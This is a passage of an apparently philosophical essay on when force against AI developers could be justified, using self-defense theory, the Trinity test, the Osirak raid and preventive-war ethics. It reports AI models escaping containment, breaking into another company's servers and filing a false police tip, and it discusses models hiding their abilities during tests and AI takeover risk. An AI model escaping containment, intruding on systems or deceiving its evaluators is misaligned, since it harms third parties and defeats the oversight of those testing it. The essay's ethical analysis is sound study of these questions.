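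AISI's case is harder for the culpability account. The institute knowingly accepted a risk, but that may have been right with weaker models, and tests like these help protect the public. Its mistake was failing to reconsider the risk as the models improved. That resembles the parents' mistake, so Alexander and Ferzan might find nobody to blame. On McMahan's view, those responsible would be liable to the modest harm needed to stop the attack on the software project, such as losing their test machines. Anthropic, whose model did most of the damage, might bear some of the responsibility, though AISI chose the conditions.

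The false police tip involved the least harm. Someone at Anthropic had considered what the model might do on real websites and written a list of prohibitions, but the list had a gap. Anthropic could have foreseen that a model inventing its own tasks would fill in a form, and one more line of instructions might have prevented it, so this was probably negligent. But the tip threatened only to waste some police time, which would justify blocking the model's access to the site and very little else. The four intrusions during hacking exercises were more serious. Anthropic relied on a partner's test environment without making sure it was closed, and one intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone knowingly took that risk.

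Thomson's rights-based account treats all these cases alike. If Hugging Face has a right that OpenAI's systems stay out of its servers, it may defend that right whether or not OpenAI was careful. The account is simple to apply, but it can't explain why a defender should take more trouble to spare a careful company than a careless one.

None of the accounts would have permitted strikes on buildings or the killing of engineers in any of these cases, because such measures would have been grossly disproportionate and there were far easier ways to stop the models. If Hugging Face had known on July 12 where the intrusion came from, a phone call to OpenAI would probably have been enough.

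### Whether the danger is over

After OpenAI had stopped its tests and quarantined the model, disabling OpenAI's machines would not have protected Hugging Face, so it would no longer have counted as defense. Hugging Face might still be entitled to compensation, and a regulator might have good reason to fine OpenAI.

A developer can remain dangerous after it fixes the cause of an accident, just as a driver who repairs his brakes after a crash may still never check his tires. OpenAI's September escape suggests that its first repairs were incomplete, because another model got out of a closed environment within a month of the company's postmortem. The repairs also seem to have done some good, since the alert came in minutes instead of days and the model apparently did nothing worse than reach a chatbot. OpenAI then stopped the risky work for eleven days. During that pause, force against OpenAI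 to prevent another escape in training would have been unnecessary. After October 1, a government that wanted to use force would have needed evidence about the new safeguards. The July accident could be part of that evidence, but would not have been enough on its own.

A developer can also reform completely and still be responsible for a continuing danger. Suppose that the model in Anthropic's January incident had left a harmful program running on a stranger's server, and that the program was still doing damage when the company discovered the intrusion in August. Even if Anthropic had excellent safeguards by then, it would still have been responsible for the program because of what it had failed to do in January. On McMahan's account, the people behind that failure could be liable to harm needed to stop the program. If they could stop it by shutting down a profitable service for a week, they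 would have to do so, and others could force them to if they refused.

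## The developer who was warned: the Trinity test and estimates of AI catastrophe

A developer who has been warned of a danger can't say, as a negligent developer can, that it never crossed her mind. In 1942, some of the physicists who went on to build the first atomic bomb heard a warning that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They investigated, concluded that this wouldn't happen, and tested the bomb three years later.

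### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

Edward Teller asked at a small meeting in Berkeley, California, whether an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but light nuclei can also release energy by fusing if they are hot enough. The heat from fusing nitrogen could make more nitrogen fuse nearby, and the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the idea with his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that the two men thought they would need more experiments to rule it out.

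Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled working on the problem in 1942 and finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later analyzed it more thoroughly, and he, Teller and a technician named Cloyd Marvin wrote up the analysis in a secret report in 1946.

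A fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot air loses energy mainly as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men estimated it from the size of the nuclei, which gave a high figure. They also assumed that each fusion released a great deal of energy. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, which meant that much larger bombs would be less safe. The three men couldn't entirely exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

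The first test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Enrico Fermi tried to relieve the tension by taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge used a new accelerator to measure the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski and his colleagues had assumed.

Wiescher and Langanke think nobody in 1945 could have called ignition impossible without the measurements, but Bethe thought it was simply impossible. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, but Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of her quotations from Compton closely match his memoir, which makes it doubtful how much of the interview took place.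 Bethe seems to be right about the physics, because a calculation that assumes the worst doesn't need exact data, though the calculation could still have contained a mistake.

### What the physicists owed to everyone else

More than two billion people were alive in 1945, and nobody asked them whether they would accept even a tiny chance of the world ending. Asking them would have revealed the bomb to Germany and Japan.

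In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a more general problem with consent, which he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone who might suffer from a large project could veto it, no large project would go ahead, but if they can't, some people will bear risks they never accepted. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic approval instead of everyone's individual consent. That would be an improvement, though people in Argentina would have no vote in a United States election.

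People who can't ask for consent should at least take more care. It seems fair to expect them to investigate honestly, to assume the worst where they lack evidence, and to stop if what they find is bad. The physicists did fairly well by this standard. They also had reason to take Teller's alarm seriously, because he wanted to build even bigger bombs and had nothing to gain by inventing a danger. Their main failing was that everyone who checked the calculations worked for the project. Bethe (1946) did not give the public an explanation until eight months after the test.

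The physicists have a weaker defense for endangering the people who lived downwind of the test. The fallout was a real danger, and the physicists knew about it. The army evacuated nobody and told the newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up.

Suppose somebody who had heard only Teller's original question had killed Oppenheimer in July 1945 to save the atmosphere. The atmosphere was never in danger, so Oppenheimer wasn't liable to be killed on that ground under the responsibility account. He wasn't liable under the culpability account either, because he and his colleagues had investigated the risk. If they had ignored Teller's question, they would have been reckless with everyone's lives, but killing them would still have saved nobody.

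### Häggström's comparison

Häggström compares Trinity with OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report discussed whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The company thought it probably couldn't yet, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds this eerily similar to the end of the 1946 report, and in both cases the project went ahead.

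The evidence was of different kinds, though. Konopinski and his colleagues could explain why the fire would go out, while OpenAI had mostly observed that its model failed certain tests. Häggström points out that nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, and that a clever enough model might hide its abilities during the tests. The results are then trustworthy only if the developer already knows the model isn't deceiving anyone. AI developers also have no equivalent of Bethe's appeal to the stars, which contain the same elements as air and water and are much hotter inside than the air around an atomic bomb, yet burn for billions of years without exploding.

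### What company leaders and researchers have said

AI developers have received many warnings, including some well-known ones from their own leaders. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects this and other estimates. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023. In a survey of AI researchers that year, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

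More recent warnings have been at least as alarming. In September 2025 Amodei said there was a 25 percent chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly". *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that one of the company's top researchers gave this estimate a year later, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his explanation that people who tried to stop the AI would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and thinks the laboratories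 should stop improving their algorithms now.

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Christiano thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but not necessarily everyone. Amodei's phrase could cover a dictatorship that uses AI as well as an AI that escapes control. Nobody calculated any of the numbers the way Konopinski calculated energy losses, so they are best read as records of how worried informed people are.

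On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's 25 percent estimate and a 2015 essay in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They also cite Anthropic's warning, in a document filed that week for its share offering, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

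The plaintiffs sued under California's unfair competition law, so the judge won't have to decide whether anyone is liable to defensive harm. But if the leaders meant what they are quoted as saying, they can't claim that they didn't know about the danger. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of doom draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. An executive who exaggerated the danger to impress investors would be dishonest, but perhaps not reckless.

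A forecast about future AI can be alarming even if the models already in use are fairly safe. In August 2025 Häggström granted that the companies' safety tests seemed to have worked so far, in the sense that no released model had caused a society-wide disaster. He thought this was mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to seriously challenge the tests.

If outside evaluators decided that a company's newest models posed little risk, mainly because they were too weak to do much harm, that verdict would give the company some protection for those models but not for more capable ones. Bethe made a similar point in 1946, when he wrote that every improved bomb would need a detailed new analysis before anyone tested it.

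### How a warning changes a developer's position

On McMahan's responsibility account, a warning can make a previously unforeseeable harm foreseeable. If a stranger had told the man with the rigged phone that pressing "send" might set off a bomb, he could no longer compare himself to someone falling off a cliff. The leaders of frontier AI companies already knew their work was risky, so a specific warning matters to them mainly because it gives them something to investigate.

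How thoroughly developers must investigate a warning depends on how bad the harm would be, how credible the warning is and how burdensome the investigation would be. Teller's question was worth investigating even though the catastrophe he raised was unlikely, because no harm could have been worse and a few physicists could work on the question without delaying the bomb. Similarly, a company that hears that its next model may be able to escape should usually delay the model for some weeks to test it, even if the company thinks the warning is probably mistaken.

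Suppose a safety researcher sends the head of an AI company a memo arguing that a planned system has a serious chance of getting out of control and killing a great many people. How we should judge the company head depends heavily on what she does next.

She may never read the memo. If she gets a hundred a day and overlooks this one, she is negligent at worst, and philosophers who doubt that negligence is culpable will say she isn't to blame. But if she sees the subject line and deletes the memo because she is busy, she knows she may be ignoring a danger to other people, which makes her reckless. The distinction matters in a lawsuit over OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its models had escaped, which leaves open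 whether it was reckless or only negligent.

She may instead ask capable people, including some who don't work for her, to examine the memo, and they may find a mistake in it. If she goes ahead because they found the mistake and the system threatens people anyway, she is much like the careful driver, who is liable on McMahan's account but not on the culpability account.

Third, she might find the memo convincing and go ahead anyway. She then knowingly takes the risk, so she is reckless unless she has a good enough reason to take it.

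Finally, she may suspect that the memo is right and cancel the test that would settle the matter. Lawyers call this willful blindness. The US Supreme Court held in a 2011 patent case that it requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. People who meet this standard can't defend themselves by saying they didn't know. In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), the legal philosopher David Luban divided such people into foxes and ostriches. A fox means to go ahead whatever the test would show, and wants to be able to deny knowing about the danger. An ostrich avoids the result because she couldn't face acting on it. The fox seems at least as bad as someone who knows the danger and goes ahead, because she has planned her excuse. The ostrich might have stopped if someone had shown her the result, but she too realizes that other people may die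 because she would rather not look, which is enough to make her reckless.

### Going ahead at 10 percent

Suppose the head of the company says the new system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and she approves it. Can she still be non-culpable?

The developer knows about the risk and imposes it on people who haven't agreed to it, so she is reckless unless the benefits justify it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he may jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Hardly anyone would agree, and the developer doesn't even ask. AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, but a 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the system would have to prevent every death in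 the world for about 13 years to offset them. Even that wouldn't be enough, because a lesser-evil justification requires the harm averted to be far greater than the harm done.

Some people would accept only a lower risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were below 2 percent, because AI might save us from other disasters. Häggström points out that if each company applied such a limit to each release, and every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Scher and colleagues add that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against events that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

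So a developer who really believes that her own system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and goes ahead for the ordinary benefits of AI, is culpable. Even Ferzan, who thinks negligence is not culpable, would have to agree, because the developer has knowingly chosen to impose a risk for reasons that don't justify it. If the system then does pose a threat, she is liable to defensive harm on the culpability account as well as on McMahan's. She could even be liable to be killed if nothing less would stop a threat to billions of people. But violence is unnecessary while a court or a regulator can still order her to stop.

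But few real developers fit this description. Amodei's 25 percent estimate is about AI as a whole, and the chance might be nearly the same if Anthropic closed tomorrow. To judge whether he is reckless, we would have to know how much he thinks his own company raises or lowers the risk. Christiano doesn't fit either. He sits on a board, but he wants the laboratories to pause the work that worries him most.

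### If stopping would be worse

The usual defense of continuing to develop AI is that if a careful company left the race, someone worse would win it. On McMahan's account, this reason may not protect the company's leaders from liability if their system is about to cause a disaster. It does affect whether they are culpable, because a company head who reasonably believes that the world would be in more danger without her in the race isn't reckless, however high her estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

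Still, the belief is convenient, so she ought to keep checking it. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on despite the danger because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity. In a world of 2.3 billion people, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. If Compton and Oppenheimer had still thought the risk was that high, they would have needed a new reason to go ahead.

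Several companies can also make the same excuse. Each may be right that the others would carry on without it, although together they create the whole danger. Scher and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, which only coordination among companies and governments can solve. A company that believes this should at least try to arrange for everyone to stop together. That may be legally risky. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit accusing four companies of unlawfully agreeing to slow down. But no company breaks competition law by asking a government to impose the same limits on everyone. A company that lobbies against such limits will struggle to argue that it would stop if the others did.

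### Sincere disagreement and false alarms

A developer who has properly looked into estimates of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and concluded that they are wrong isn't reckless. But sincerity alone doesn't excuse a developer. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship full of emigrants. He talks himself out of them by thinking of all the voyages the ship has survived, and it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because, however sincere he was, he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had.

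Bethe did have that right, because he had worked through the problem and other physicists could check his reasoning. An AI developer who dismisses the danger should likewise be able to explain where the critics go wrong. She should also ask how sure she is. If she thinks there is no danger but admits a one-in-ten chance that the critics' estimate of 10 percent is right, then by her own reckoning the risk is 1 percent, the same as on Häggström's drawbridge.

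She may reply that people are always predicting the end of the world. Teller's alarm was false, and so was the fear, widespread in 2008, that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If every such warning obliged people to stop, anyone could halt any project by imagining a disaster. This is a good objection to stopping at every warning, but not to investigating. The physicists at Geneva investigated, and pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm.

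The record of false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a warning of human extinction that came true. Any such warning we can look back on was either false or led people to avert the danger. Warnings about smaller AI accidents can come true without killing everyone, and some did in 2026. False alarms still count strongly against using force too quickly. A government that had bombed Los Alamos because of Teller's question would have killed many people to prevent something that couldn't happen.

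### Warnings from a rival government

Suppose the Chinese government tells an American company that its next system is likely to escape control. The company will suspect that China only wants to catch up, and it may be right. Independent scientists usually have less to gain from slowing the company down, although some have careers or reputations that depend on the danger being real.

A motive to lie makes someone's word less reliable, but it doesn't affect evidence the company can check for itself. If the Chinese government sends records showing that a similar model copied itself onto outside machines, the company must investigate just as it would if a professor had sent them. It may even have to take the government more seriously than the professor, because spies and military laboratories sometimes have information that universities don't. If the government only demands that the company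 stop and says its evidence is secret, the company has learned very little about the danger. It should ask for more, and perhaps suggest that a neutral expert see the evidence in confidence.

A demand of this kind gives the company notice that a foreign state may use force, so its staff can't complain later that they weren't warned. But a threat of force doesn't make their system any more dangerous, or make them reckless for carrying on. Otherwise any government could make its rivals liable to attack just by threatening them. The company can also judge the warning by what the government does at home. If Chinese laboratories are building the same kind of system as fast as they can, their government probably doesn't believe its own warning, or else it is taking the same risk with everyone's lives.

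## The program that is not yet dangerous: the future killer and the paralyzed victim

If a government used force because it feared a foreign laboratory's next AI system, it would be wrecking data centers or arresting engineers over something that doesn't exist yet. Many writers on the ethics of war think such preventive force is unjust, because people who don't yet threaten anyone have done nothing to become liable.

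The objection is old. *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (McMahan, 2006) quotes the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who argued in 1539 that a prince may not draw the sword against his own subjects unless they have done wrong, and that he has no greater authority over foreigners. *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* (McMahan, 2007) explains that the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius allowed force against a distant danger only as part of punishing a crime the enemy had already begun. Michael Walzer, the best-known modern just war theorist, objected in 1977 that a preventive war is a war on soldiers engaged in "entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". In traditional just war theory, soldiers lose their protection from attack by actively threatening others. On this view, a preventive war has no legitimate targets, because soldiers drilling at their base in peacetime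 threaten nobody.

One reply is that all defense is preventive, since nobody can defend themselves against a blow that has already landed. Perhaps an attack in progress matters only as evidence of more harm to come, and even that evidence is imperfect, because the attacker may be incompetent, repent or suddenly fall ill. If so, a government with good enough evidence about the future would have no reason to wait for an attack to begin. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, similarly holds that preventive war could occasionally be moral and that most objections to it are about evidence.

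### The child with a gene for murder

McMahan tests this reply with a hypothetical five-year-old boy who has a rare combination of genes. Scientists have found that more than 99 percent of people with this combination become serial killers, even after the best available treatment. The boy torments animals and bullies his playmates, but he has committed no crime.

The evidence that the boy will kill is stronger than the evidence about most people who have already committed a violent crime. Yet he has done nothing to lose his rights, so locking him up for life would wrong him. McMahan thinks we might be justified in doing it anyway, much as we may quarantine someone, but we would then owe the boy compensation that we don't owe a convicted murderer.

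Some predictions about AI companies resemble the prediction about the boy. A forecaster might be 99 percent sure that a new laboratory, under pressure from investors and rivals, will one day release a system it can't control. If the founders have so far only rented an office and hired some graduates, the forecast doesn't make them liable to anything, though it might help justify restricting them as a lesser evil.

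### The paralyzed victim

In another of McMahan's cases, you have an illness that in about a week will leave you completely but temporarily paralyzed. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him explaining his plan to an accomplice, and you find a diary in which he has worked out the details and written that the prospect of prison won't deter him. You go to the police, but he used to be a psychiatrist and persuades them that you are delusional. You can't hide, because only one hospital can keep you alive. You can save yourself only by killing him now, while you can still move.

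McMahan thinks you may. The attack is at least a week away, but your enemy has already done something to bring it about, so he isn't innocent in the way the boy is. McMahan then describes three grounds on which a person can be liable to preventive force.

The most secure ground for liability before an attack is a present offense that raises the risk of that attack. In one example, a violent husband is holding his wife captive two days before the army sends him overseas for a year. He is drunk, menacing and convinced that she will be unfaithful while he is away, and she reasonably fears for her life. McMahan thinks that two more days of captivity would not justify killing him in his sleep, but that the captivity and the danger to her life together could. The offense must be something that could in principle justify defensive force, and it must make him responsible now for a greater risk of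 attack later. If his only present offense were cheating on his taxes, he wouldn't be liable. In the clearest cases, the offense also contributes to causing the later attack.

Preparation is another ground, and it is the one that applies to the enemy with the diary. Conspiracy laws similarly make it a crime to plan certain crimes. McMahan's example from international politics is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Israel had reason to fear that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The reactor was also about to start operating, after which bombing it would have released radioactive material. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the raid was legitimate, partly because he believes it caused no casualties. In fact it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, so the example is less clear-cut than he supposes.

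The most controversial ground for liability is intention alone. McMahan changes the paralysis case so that your enemy has made no plans but has decided to kill you, and tells you so because he wants you to know that he has beaten you. McMahan thinks the enemy is still liable to be killed. By deciding to kill you, he has greatly increased the chance that someone will murder you, and he is responsible for that increase. His announcement matters only as evidence of his decision.

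### McMahan's doubts about states, and his later essay

McMahan argues that preventive force can be just, but that governments will hardly ever have the evidence to justify a preventive war. Intentions are private, and we have no instrument to read them. A state is harder to predict than a single enemy, because many officials with conflicting aims and pressures decide what it does. He invites readers to look through last month's newspapers and count how many predictions about states came true. Preventive wars also kill many people who had no part in planning the feared attack, such as soldiers who have not yet been mobilized.

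McMahan returned to the subject in "The Conditions of Liability to Preventive Attack" (2013). According to van der Vossen (2013), in *Review of D. Chatterjee (ed.), The Ethics of Preventive War*, he argues that two conditions are together sufficient for liability: "a blameworthy intention and an increase in the objective probability" that somebody will be wrongly killed. This is close to his earlier view, and Rigstad (2015), in *The Ethics of Preventive War, Edited by Deen K. Chatterjee*, calls the essay "not entirely new". The main change is that McMahan became more willing to hold soldiers liable when they don't know that their leaders are planning an attack.

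Rigstad agrees with C. A. J. Coady, another contributor to the same book, that McMahan's cases are too artificial and could encourage real rights violations. That is a reasonable worry about officials who might compare a foreign government to the man with the diary. But the boy's case still shows that being nearly certain someone will do harm doesn't make them liable.

### Ferzan on why imminence matters

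Many legal scholars think the law requires a threat to be imminent only because force is rarely necessary before the threat is imminent. One of them, Paul Robinson, imagines a kidnapper who tells his captive he will kill him in a week. The captive could escape by killing the kidnapper when he brings the daily food. Robinson says the captive needn't wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife.

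In *Defending Imminence* (2004), written before her defense of the culpability account, Ferzan disagrees about what such cases show. She accepts that the captive may kill the kidnapper, but says the kidnapping is enough to justify it, regardless of what he has threatened to do next week. She would say the same about a wife who can't escape a husband holding her captive.

In Ferzan's own example, a man is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend suspects nothing, but he is jealous, carries a gun and draws quickly. The man reasonably believes that the wife will confess one day and that her husband will then shoot him before he can react. If people were allowed to defend themselves as early as they needed to, the man would be allowed to kill his friend now, although the friend has no thought of hurting anyone. Ferzan concludes that the right of self-defense comes from *aggression*,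 which requires the other person to have acted, and that a defender's need limits this right but can't create it.

Ferzan doesn't require the harm to be seconds away. In an example she takes from the legal scholar Robert Schopp, two hikers crossing a desert are nearly out of water. One has repeatedly tried to kill the other, who now has a sprained ankle. The attacker walks past with a box of rat poison, vowing to poison the next water hole. Ferzan thinks the injured hiker is permitted to kill him at once, because he is already committing aggression. Her disagreement with McMahan is about people who have only formed an intention. She argues that it is hard to tell a new intention from a passing fancy, and that people often abandon their intentions or would carry them out only in certain circumstances.

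Ferzan also warns that without a requirement of aggression, two hostile countries stockpiling weapons could each claim a right to attack the other. The United States and China could make the same claim about each other's AI programs if the possibility of a future accident were enough to justify an attack.

### Why accidents are different

Your enemy in the paralysis case wants you dead. The soldiers in McMahan's later work don't know about the planned attack, but their leaders do and intend it. Nobody intends an AI accident. The head of an AI company that is going to lose control of its next system wants that system to work, and she would be horrified to learn what was going to happen.

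Intention matters in the paralysis case partly because it makes your enemy responsible for the danger, and partly because it makes him persistent. He would follow you to another hospital, and he would buy another knife if somebody took his. Developers who mean no harm have no reason to get around other people's defenses, and they may help to strengthen them. A misaligned AI system could be as persistent as your enemy, but until somebody builds it, a government only has to deal with the developers.

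Some philosophers don't think liability requires intention. Vallentyne (2022), in *Enforcement Rights against Non-Culpable Non-just Intrusion*, argues that a person can have a right to kill an attacker even when the attack is far in the future. Thomson's rights-based account doesn't require intention either. But if that account covers rights violations many years away, the boy with the gene seems to be liable at age five.

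In his 2007 comment, McMahan raises a similar problem about a long war with an aggressor that conscripts everyone. The aggressor's high school students will be attacking you in a few years, yet they aren't liable to be killed now. Students who are learning to train neural networks are even further from threatening anyone. Developers can be liable in advance for an accident only if they have already done something that connects them to it.

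### What could take the place of intention

The captive wife's case is a promising model for AI because McMahan never says that her husband has decided to kill her. He is liable because of what he is already doing and where it is likely to lead. An AI program could be similar if its current work is dangerous. Suppose a quarry company keeps unstable explosives in a shed beside a village and takes another delivery every month. Nobody at the company wants an explosion. If talking has failed, the villagers may still stop the next delivery, because the shed already endangers them and each delivery increases the danger.

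If a laboratory's models keep escaping from their test environments while it trains stronger ones to run there, the laboratory is in much the same position as the quarry company. The escapes could justify some defensive force, such as cutting off the test machines. They are also evidence that the laboratory can't contain its models, and the same weaknesses would let a stronger model out. A government could therefore consider the present and future dangers together, as McMahan does with the captivity and the threat to the wife's life. Together, the dangers might justify sabotaging the next training run, even though the escapes alone would justify much less. If the laboratory had only infringed copyrights, its offense would be more like the husband's tax fraud.

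Suppose that a laboratory's current work is safe, but its leaders have a settled plan to train a system that nobody will be able to control. They have bought the chips and set a date, so they have prepared as much as the enemy with the diary. But although they intend to train the system, they do not intend to harm anybody with it.

We can change the paralysis case to match. You are lying paralyzed in a hospital ward, and an electrician has drawn up a detailed plan to cut off the ward's power next Tuesday. He thinks the ward is empty, but without power your breathing machine will stop. If he has no reason to suspect that you are there, his intention isn't blameworthy and he doesn't meet McMahan's two conditions. He could still be liable, because McMahan says only that those conditions are sufficient. But a much better way to stop him is to tell him that you are there. He will then cancel the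 power cut, whereas the enemy with the diary already knows that his plan will kill you.

If the electrician hears about you and decides to cut the power anyway, his intention becomes blameworthy because he is planning to be reckless, even though he doesn't want you to die. The same goes for developers who see convincing evidence that they won't be able to control a system and keep preparing to train it. A plan to take an unjustified risk can then play much of the role that a plan to kill plays in McMahan's argument. The case is less clear if the developers study the evidence and honestly disagree. They are responsible for raising the risk if the critics are right, but they may not be to blame, so McMahan's formula doesn't clearly apply to them.

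A breach of a safety duty could also connect developers to a future accident. Suppose several governments have agreed that no laboratory may train a model above a certain size until outsiders have tested its containment, and a laboratory starts preparing to train one without the test. This breach is a present wrong, whatever the staff intend. McMahan argued similarly that Iraq's weapons, if they had existed in 2003, would have broken a ceasefire agreement as well as creating a danger.

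Tadros bases liability on enforceable duties, so a breach more easily supports liability on his view. If the laboratory has an enforceable duty to accept the test, others may be entitled to block the training run until it complies. The duty covers only a few weeks' delay, so enforcing it wouldn't justify bombing the building. The breach must also be relevant to the danger. A laboratory that files its safety report a month late has broken a rule, but may not have made an accident any more likely. Without an agreement, governments and developers will often disagree about what the duty is.

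### When someone must still decide to deploy

Timing matters less than how many decisions people still have to make before an AI system can do harm. Suppose one laboratory will train its system on internet-connected machines, and the system may escape during training without anyone deciding to release it. Another will train its system on sealed machines, and that system can do no harm unless the company's board later votes to connect it to power grids.

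Once the first laboratory starts training, it is like someone who has lit a long fuse. The explosion may be months away, but nobody has to do anything else to cause it. Anyone who used force against the training run would then be responding to a past act, even if the harm wasn't imminent in the ordinary sense. Before training starts, the laboratory still has to decide whether to go ahead, and its staff are liable only if their current work, their plans or a breach of duty makes them so.

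People at the second laboratory can finish training the system and still do no wrong, because the board may vote against deployment. Predicting that the board will approve it is like the prediction about the boy. If the directors have promised customers that they will connect the system whatever the tests show, they are more like the enemy with the diary. The engineers who trained the system may not share that plan, and some may have good reason to expect the board to refuse.

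The opportunity to stop later also affects whether force is necessary. Suppose that each program has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if no outsider interferes, and that a government can attempt sabotage only once. An attempt before training has a 90 percent chance of succeeding against either program.

If the first laboratory's system escapes, nobody will be able to stop it. Early sabotage would therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 2 percent, a gain of 18 percentage points. The government could wait for the second laboratory's board to vote and still have a 60 percent chance of blocking the deployment. Waiting would leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, so early sabotage would gain only 6 points. If the government were just as likely to succeed after the vote as before training, early sabotage would gain nothing and would be unnecessary.

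The government may not get that later chance. The company could deploy the system with a single command, or copy it to places the government can't reach. As with Osirak, the last good opportunity to act might come well before the danger. This makes early force more likely to be necessary, but as Ferzan argues about the jealous friend, it doesn't make the directors any more liable, since they have done nothing new.

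The developers' own ability to stop also matters. Ferzan notes that she and Alexander think a person commits a culpable act only when she has released a risk she no longer controls. Alexander adds that people with malicious intentions can't complain about force before then, but this doesn't apply to developers who mean no harm. On this view, such developers might not become liable until their system was beyond their control, when attacking them would probably achieve little. Ferzan and Alexander could reply that developers lose control of some of the risk as soon as training begins, because the system might escape before anyone can react. Reckless developers would then be liable earlier, but only once they had started the dangerous run.

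### Evidence about a system nobody has built

McMahan doubts that governments can have good enough evidence for a preventive war, because it is hard to predict what people will decide. To predict an AI accident, a government must also predict how a system that does not yet exist will behave, which even its developers may be unable to do. Both predictions are needed for the second laboratory's program, because an accident would happen only if the board approved the system and the system then failed.

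Mistakes are also harder to excuse when nobody means any harm. McMahan says the most attractive feature of Ferzan's account may be that it makes the culpable person bear the burden of uncertainty. On her view, you don't wrong someone who is culpably trying to kill you if you use more force than you need. A government that overestimates the danger from a well-meaning laboratory can't rely on this, because the people harmed by its mistake may be blameless.

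The philosopher Stephen Nathanson would forbid all preventive wars for a related reason. He argues that leaders are fallible and often reckless, so any rule that permits some preventive wars will lead to unnecessary ones. Van der Vossen objects that Nathanson hasn't compared the dangers of a ban with those of other rules, such as one that lets international institutions restrain governments. A ban on preventive war would still allow milder measures, including sanctions and perhaps some sabotage.

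Evidence about accidents is in one respect easier to get than evidence about intentions, because an outside expert can check whether a laboratory's machines are connected to the internet and whether its staff can shut them down. But most of that evidence is inside the laboratory, so a foreign government would have to ask for access.

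## The state that refuses inspection: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

A state may refuse to let a foreign government inspect its AI program. Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for seven years and kept them out for nearly four more. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. Did Iraq's refusal make anyone there liable to attack?

### What Iraq agreed to, and what it did

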